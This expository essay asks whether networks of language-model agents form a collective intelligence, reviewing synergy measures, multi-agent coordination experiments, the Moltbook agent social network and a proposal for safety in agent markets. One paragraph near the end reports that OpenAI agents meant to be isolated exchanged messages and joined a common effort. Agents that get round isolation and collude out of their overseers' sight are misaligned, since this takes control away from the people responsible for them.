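Information theory offers ways to make emergence more precise by measuring the information that parts provide jointly. For example, two fair coin tosses can be written as bits, with 1 for heads and 0 for tails. Combining the bits by "exclusive or", or XOR, gives 1 if they differ and 0 if they match.

| First bit | Second bit | XOR |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
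| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

Someone who sees only the first bit learns nothing about the result, which is still equally likely to be 0 or 1. The second bit alone is just as useless, but both together fix the result completely. Information that parts provide only in combination is called synergy. A simple measure of it is

S = I(both bits; result) − I(first bit; result) − I(second bit; result)

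where I is the amount, in bits, by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The next table compares XOR with two other arrangements. In the AND rule, the result is 1 only if both bits are 1. In the last row, the second bit is a copy of the first and the result is the same again.

| Arrangement | Information from first bit | Information from second bit | Information from both | S |
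|---|---|---|---|---|
| XOR | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| AND | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.81 | 0.19 |
| Copies | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |

Copies score negative because they are redundant, meaning each part already provides what the other does. S is synergy minus redundancy, so it doesn't show how much of each is present. Researchers have developed finer measures that separate the two, and they can calculate these for any group whose behaviour they can record, including a group of language-model agents.

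A high score alone is not evidence of cognition. An XOR gate, an electronic part that performs only this operation, gets the maximum score although it remembers and learns nothing. Chalmers mentions XOR gates, along with filing cabinets, as things that trivially have properties their parts lack. Signals only pass forwards through the gate, so it has no integrated information in Tononi's sense either. Engineers even build synergy into the internet deliberately. In the simplest form of encryption, a program combines each bit of a message with a random bit by XOR. An eavesdropper who has only the coded text or only the random bits can't read the message, but someone with both can recover all of it.

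Synergy may also concern something useless or harmful, such as a link that fails only when exactly one of two servers is active. And a network can become better coordinated while its synergy falls. If one server discovers a fraudulent hotel and broadcasts a warning, every server soon holds the same information, and the travellers need that redundancy.

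## What networked language-model agents have shown

Language models are programs trained on huge amounts of text to produce text. Developers turn a model into an agent by giving it tools, such as a web browser, and letting it act on the results over many steps. These agents can divide up work, message each other and vote on each other's contributions, so researchers can now observe some of what earlier writers on the global brain could only imagine.

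### Ten agents and a hidden number

In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Riedl (2025) used measures of synergy to find out when separate agents become a coordinated group. In his game, ten agents each pick a whole number from 0 to 50, and the numbers must add up to a hidden target. After each round, the agents learn only whether the sum was too high or too low. They can't see each other's guesses and don't know how many agents are playing.

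Agents that all behave alike usually can't win, because ten equal whole numbers always add up to a multiple of ten. If the target is 125, the group swings forever between all guessing 12, which totals 120, and all guessing 13, which totals 130. It would win if five agents guessed 12 and five guessed 13, but nobody tells them which five should guess which number.

Riedl first ran 7,150 games with groups of 3 to 15 agents. Each extra agent reduced the odds of success by about 8%. Raising the models' temperature setting from 0 to 1, which makes their output more random, increased the odds by about 50%. Randomness presumably helps because it stops identical agents from making identical guesses.

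In the main experiment, 200 groups played under each of three sets of instructions, all using OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The plain instructions gave the rules and advised agents to keep guessing the middle of the remaining range. The second set also gave each agent a name, an occupation and a personality. The third added advice to think about what the other agents might guess and to choose a number that complements theirs.

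Only the third set of instructions produced clear signs of coordination. Riedl measured how much information three agents' guesses together gave about the group's error in the next round. After he corrected for chance and trends over time, the amount was about zero under the first two sets and clearly positive under the third. With the third set, more groups also had agents with distinct roles, such as consistently guessing higher than the rest.

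This coordination didn't clearly help the groups win, since their success rates did not differ significantly between the three sets of instructions. The evidence for synergy is also mixed. A test for synergy between pairs of agents was significant in 37% of groups with plain instructions, 44% with characters and only 18% with the third set. In one stricter analysis, which accounted for what agents would do if they just kept halving the range, only groups with the third set showed synergy. In another analysis of the same games, the other two did and groups with the third set did not.

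Riedl also tested whether the group's total error predicts its own next value better than the separate guesses do. The result was significant in about 3.5% of groups, fewer than the roughly 5% that a well-calibrated test would give by chance. Riedl relies instead on results combined across all groups, which were highly significant.

Synergy and redundancy together predicted which groups would win, but neither did alone. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) interprets this as a balance: redundancy keeps the agents aimed at the same target, and synergy gives them complementary roles. The results also depended on the model. Groups using Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest model Riedl tried, mostly kept swinging between too high and too low. Agents using Qwen3, which reasons at length before answering, sometimes got stuck reasoning endlessly about the game.

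Riedl's groups pass the test of sharing information only in a very limited way, because all the agents receive in common is "too high" or "too low". The agents adjust during a game but keep nothing for the next one. They all have the same goal, so there are no conflicts to settle, and Riedl didn't replace any of them during play. The game shows that agents can coordinate without a leader or competition between groups. But Riedl told the agents to complement each other, so they didn't discover that for themselves.

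### When more agents make the result worse

Riedl did not set out to show that a group beats a single agent. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, made that comparison with nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six sets of practical tasks. They tested a single agent and four kinds of team:

- Independent agents work alone, and a final step joins their answers without checking them.
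- Decentralised agents debate with each other over several rounds until they agree.
- Centralised agents work for a coordinator, which divides up the task, checks the results and combines them.
- Hybrid teams have a coordinator but also let the other agents talk among themselves.

Every arrangement had the same tools, instructions and total computing budget. The table gives each arrangement's average success rate on three of the six sets of tasks, followed by the number of turns (steps of reasoning and response) it typically needed.

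| Arrangement | Financial analysis | Repairing software | Planning | Turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 34.9% | 52.2% | 56.8% | 7.2 |
| Independent | about 55% | 44.4% | 17.0% | 11.4 |
| Decentralised | 60.9% | 49.4% | 33.2% | 26.1 |
| Centralised | 63.1% | 50.6% | 28.2% | 27.7 |
| Hybrid | 60.4% | 51.1% | 34.6% | 44.3 |

Teams did far better than a single agent at financial analysis and far worse at planning. Across all six sets of tasks, using a team barely changed performance on average (−0.3%).

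Financial analysis is easy to divide among agents. One can read company filings while another follows the news and a third looks at how a merger would affect operations. The planning tasks come from Minecraft, where each step depends on the one before. To make a stone wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone into place and crafted the wall. A centralised team assigned one agent to research the recipe, another to check the inventory and a third to craft the wall. Only the third job was necessary, and the messages about the other two used up the budget.

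Kim and colleagues conclude that adding agents tends to hurt performance once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. This pattern held in 94% of the cases they checked on two of the task sets. But the statistical term for this pattern was no longer significant when they accounted for having only six task sets, so the threshold is best treated as a rough guide.

They also estimate that the number of turns grows faster than the number of agents, from about 7 for one agent to 157 for ten. With a fixed budget, they say, each agent has too little left for its own reasoning once a team has more than three or four members, although one of Google's models did best with seven. The internet is different because each operator pays for its own machines, so a new server adds computing power. But servers would still spend more time waiting for each other's messages as the network grew.

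Communication helped the teams use what their members had found out. The rate of one common error, ignoring something the team had already established, was 24.1% in independent teams, 11.2% in decentralised ones and 8.3% in centralised ones. Error amplification, an estimate of the extra work that coordination failures caused, was 17.2 times in independent teams and 4.4 times in centralised ones. The researchers put the increase in whole-task failures at only about 1.1 to 1.3 times, so the higher figure doesn't mean that independent teams gave 17 times as many wrong answers.

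Centralised teams did better with strong workers and a weak coordinator than with the reverse. Similarly, Bavelas's card-playing groups benefited from a hub even when the least able member occupied it.

On the four tests, teams of communicating agents share information reasonably well but don't carry lessons from one task to the next. A coordinator or a debate can settle disagreements about the answer, but the agents all work for the same user, so this is weak evidence of how they would handle competing interests. A centralised team would also stop working if it lost its coordinator and had no replacement.

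### A social network for agents

Moltbook, which opened in January 2026, resembles the internet more closely than either experiment because nobody gives its agents a joint task. It is a discussion site modelled on Reddit, where agents post, comment and vote. People can read it, but according to *Agents in the Wild* (2026) they can post only through an AI assistant. The agents run on OpenClaw, free software that lets owners describe an agent's personality and aims in text files. Moltbook has claimed more than 2.8 million agents on its home page, though *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026) counts about 185,000 active ones.

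That paper finds many of the same statistical regularities on Moltbook as in human online communities. But these regularities don't show that agents learn from each other or do anything useful together. In *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, Li, Li and Zhou (2026) tested for learning directly. They took each agent's posts ten at a time and picked out the 30% with the highest scores and the 30% with the lowest. If agents learned from votes, their next ten posts should have been more like the high-scoring posts and less like the low-scoring ones. On average, neither change occurred, and the results looked the same when they shuffled the scores at random.

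Li and colleagues then compared the 20 posts an agent had written before it commented on another agent's post with the 20 it wrote afterwards. The later posts had not moved toward the post it commented on any more than toward a random post from the same day. They describe this as interaction without influence. *Attraction, Not Adaptation* (2026), which covers the site's first 100 days, likewise attributes the distinct language of the site's communities to the agents they attract, not to agents adapting to one another.

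These measures compare the subjects and style of posts, so they could miss some learning. An agent that read how to fix a software fault, and fixed it, would count as unaffected if its posts didn't change. *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026) describes the site as a learning community, like the forums where programmers help each other. Individual agents may well pick up useful facts there, but that would only be evidence that the agents learn, not that the network as a whole does.

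Shared memory is easier to judge. According to *How do AI agents talk about science and research?* (2026), OpenClaw keeps a long-term store and a daily log for each agent, and the agent starts each session by reading the logs for that day and the day before. *Do Recommendation Algorithms Work When Users Are LLM Agents?* (2026) reports that these memory files are optional and stay on the owner's machine, where Moltbook can't access them. Moltbook does keep old posts, which every agent could in principle consult. But when Li and colleagues asked on the site which users were influential and which posts represented it, the agents didn't agree and tended to cite things that didn't exist. The most influential accounts also changed from day to day.

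Nobody knows how much of Moltbook's content humans wrote themselves or told agents to write. *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) tries to distinguish human influence from automatic posting by looking at when agents post. It divides the standard deviation of the gaps between an agent's posts by the average gap, and treats a result below 0.5 as a sign of automatic scheduling. An agent with gaps of 55, 60 and 65 minutes scores less than 0.1, while one with gaps of 10, 10 and 160 minutes scores more than 1. *MoltNet* (2026) reports that an analysis of this kind traced many of the site's viral episodes to humans.

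One early fashion among the agents was "Crustafarianism", a mock religion concerned with memory and identity. *Let There Be Claws* (2026) says that public records alone can't show how much of this came from people's prompts and how much from the agents. The timing of posts is an imperfect clue, because an owner can write a sermon and have an agent post it on schedule. Even a post that no person requested reflects the personality that the agent's owner wrote for it.

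Moltbook fails most of the four tests on this evidence. Messages can reach any agent but rarely change what it posts, and Li and colleagues detected no improvement in the site as a whole from either votes or comments. Agents could have used votes to settle disputes, but they ignored them. The site does keep its general character as agents come and go. The average content of its posts stabilized within days and hardly changed afterwards, while individual posts stayed varied and new phrases kept replacing old ones.

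Most of these findings come from the site's first weeks, and more capable agents with better memories might behave differently. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) also leaves open the possibility that agents have a social life so unlike ours that the usual measures miss it. Testing that would require different measures, which someone would have to specify.

### A market of specialists

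Moltbook's agents mostly talk. *Distributional AGI Safety*, by Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025), considers what might happen if agents traded services instead. Tomašev and colleagues think artificial general intelligence (AGI) could first appear as a "patchwork" of agents, none of which is generally capable. They define AGI as an AI system able to perform any task that people routinely perform. Most safety research assumes that AGI would be a single system.

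They start from the uneven abilities of current agents, which may solve a very hard problem and then fail an easy one. The tools and instructions that make an agent good at one kind of work often make it worse at others, so agents specialise. Specialists find buyers because customers have no reason to pay for the most powerful model when a cheaper specialist will do. Common communication standards let agents find each other and hand over tasks. An agent that lacks a skill can then buy it from another, and if enough skills are for sale, the network as a whole can do almost anything. A better coordinating program could bring this about suddenly, and the team doesn't rule out it happening without a coordinator.

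To illustrate, they describe a hypothetical financial report that no single agent could produce. A coordinator asks one agent to find news and company filings, a second to extract the figures and a third to run the calculations, and then writes the summary. Their other support comes from earlier research and from comparisons with companies and markets, which achieve things that no single member could. They offer no measurements of a network acquiring general ability, and they say their proposals concern future networks.

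On the financial tasks in the study by Kim and colleagues, the closest thing to a test, a coordinated team did nearly twice as well as a single agent. But the team's advantage came mainly from dividing up the work, since the single agent had the same tools. The planning tasks suggest a problem for the patchwork idea, because many jobs have steps that are hard to hand over. Teams will also add less as single models improve.

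A network could also have general ability without unified cognition, as a market could if it offered a solution to every problem but had no memory or aims of its own. Tomašev and colleagues suggest watching for networks that routinely solve problems none of their members can, and for stable, closely connected groups of agents that might act as "intelligence cores". The first sign would be evidence of ability and the second of lasting organisation, but neither would show that the network serves common ends.

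The team does not expect a market to provide those ends on its own. It warns that careful agents cost more to run and may lose business to careless ones, just as the payment server that checked hotels for fraud lost clients to a faster rival. Suppose a booking costs $1.10 with the check and $1.00 without it, and skipping the check costs travellers an average of 40 cents. A 40-cent tax on unchecked bookings would raise their price to $1.40, so travel sites would switch to the careful agent.

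Tomašev and colleagues propose taxes on this principle, along with safety certificates and deposits that misbehaving agents forfeit. They concede that it isn't always possible to estimate the costs and risks of a complex task in advance. Somebody would also have to collect the taxes and judge misbehaviour, so their market needs the kind of managers Stewart describes.

With those rules, a market of agents could do quite well on the four tests. Reputations would let results influence who gets work, penalties would settle some conflicts, and customers could switch suppliers. Information would probably remain the weak point, because each specialist would know only what its customer chose to pass on. However, nobody has yet shown that this design works.

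### Agents that are alike

Several of the agents in these studies run on the same model, which makes their coordination hard to interpret. Agents that learned from the same text may make the same choice without influencing each other.

Agreement between such agents is not enough to show collective judgement. Suppose five agents check whether a hotel is genuine, and each is right 90% of the time. If they make their mistakes independently, all five agree in about 59% of cases, and the majority is wrong in only 0.9%. If they are identical copies that always make the same mistakes, they agree every time, which can look like better coordination, but they are wrong in 10% of cases, just as a single agent would be.

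A fairer test would give one agent a fact the others don't have, such as a traveller's report that the hotel doesn't exist. If the others change their answers only when the agents can exchange messages, the agents' similarity can't explain the change.

Riedl's game avoids the simplest version of this problem, because agents that all guess the same number usually lose. But a subtler version remains, because a GPT-4.1 agent's own first idea is an excellent guide to what nine other GPT-4.1 agents will guess. Riedl suggests that groups given the third set of instructions settled on something like a Schelling point, a choice people make because they expect others to make it too. Shared training could supply these expectations before the game begins.

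Mixing models would help separate the explanations, and Kim and colleagues tried 13 mixed teams on a web-browsing task. Centralised mixed teams scored on average 12.6 percentage points lower than teams made up only of the stronger model. Decentralised mixed teams scored 2 points higher, mostly because of their stronger member. Agents therefore don't have to be identical to work together by debate, though this was a small trial on one kind of task. Models from different companies may still be similar if they learned from much of the same text.

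In August 2026, METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, and Redwood Research reported that OpenAI agents meant to be isolated had exchanged messages and that many had joined a common effort. If the messages changed what many agents did, this counts towards the first test of unified cognition. But agents with similar training might also adopt the same plan because each would have found it attractive alone.

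Heylighen and Campbell thought that giving every member of a group identical instructions could remove the conflict between the members and the group, and Tomašev and colleagues expect copies of one model to have fewer conflicting aims. This holds only while the copies serve the same interests. If a hotel and a traveller each use a copy of the same model, one copy will try to raise the price and the other will try to lower it. Agents on the internet work for millions of different owners, so a common model would help them understand each other but would not give them a common purpose.

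### Who chooses the agents

People constantly select these agents, so supporters of the global brain can't present them as examples of order without selection. Developers decide which models to release and which to withdraw. When Anthropic withdrew Claude Sonnet 3.7 in February 2026, Kim and colleagues had to leave it out of two of their six sets of tasks. Customers also choose among models, and Tomašev and colleagues point out that businesses often prefer a cheaper one that is good enough.

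This resembles natural selection only in part. A company can run thousands of exact copies of a successful model and reuse methods and data in the next one. But its engineers change the new model on purpose, whereas mutations arise regardless of whether they would help. Training also shapes each model before release, mostly by gradient descent, which counts as selection only under some definitions.

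Engineers select whole teams too. Kim and colleagues developed a formula that uses the features of a task to predict which of five team arrangements will work best. It picked the best one in 87% of new cases, compared with 20% for a random choice. A company that uses such a formula, or tries all five arrangements, keeps the one that works best as a whole and copies it for the next job. This is close to the between-group selection that sceptics consider necessary, so a well-coordinated team from a software company is weak evidence that coordination appears by itself.

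This kind of selection favours traits that the people choosing can see. As in Heylighen's network selection, customers judge an agent by its price and service and may overlook the harm it does to others. Developers who test models one at a time may also miss this harm. Selection can therefore improve individual agents for years without anyone comparing the networks they form.

People selected the models that Moltbook's agents use, but nobody has selected the network as a whole by running many versions and copying the best. Moltbook shows much less coordination than the teams that Kim and colleagues built. The lack of selection could explain this, as a sceptic would expect, but so could the lack of a common task, the lack of shared memory, or the fact that the agents had little reason to respond to each other. If the site began to improve, it would be hard to rule out the choices of the agents'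 owners as the cause, because they can rewrite an agent's instructions or switch it to a newer model at any time.
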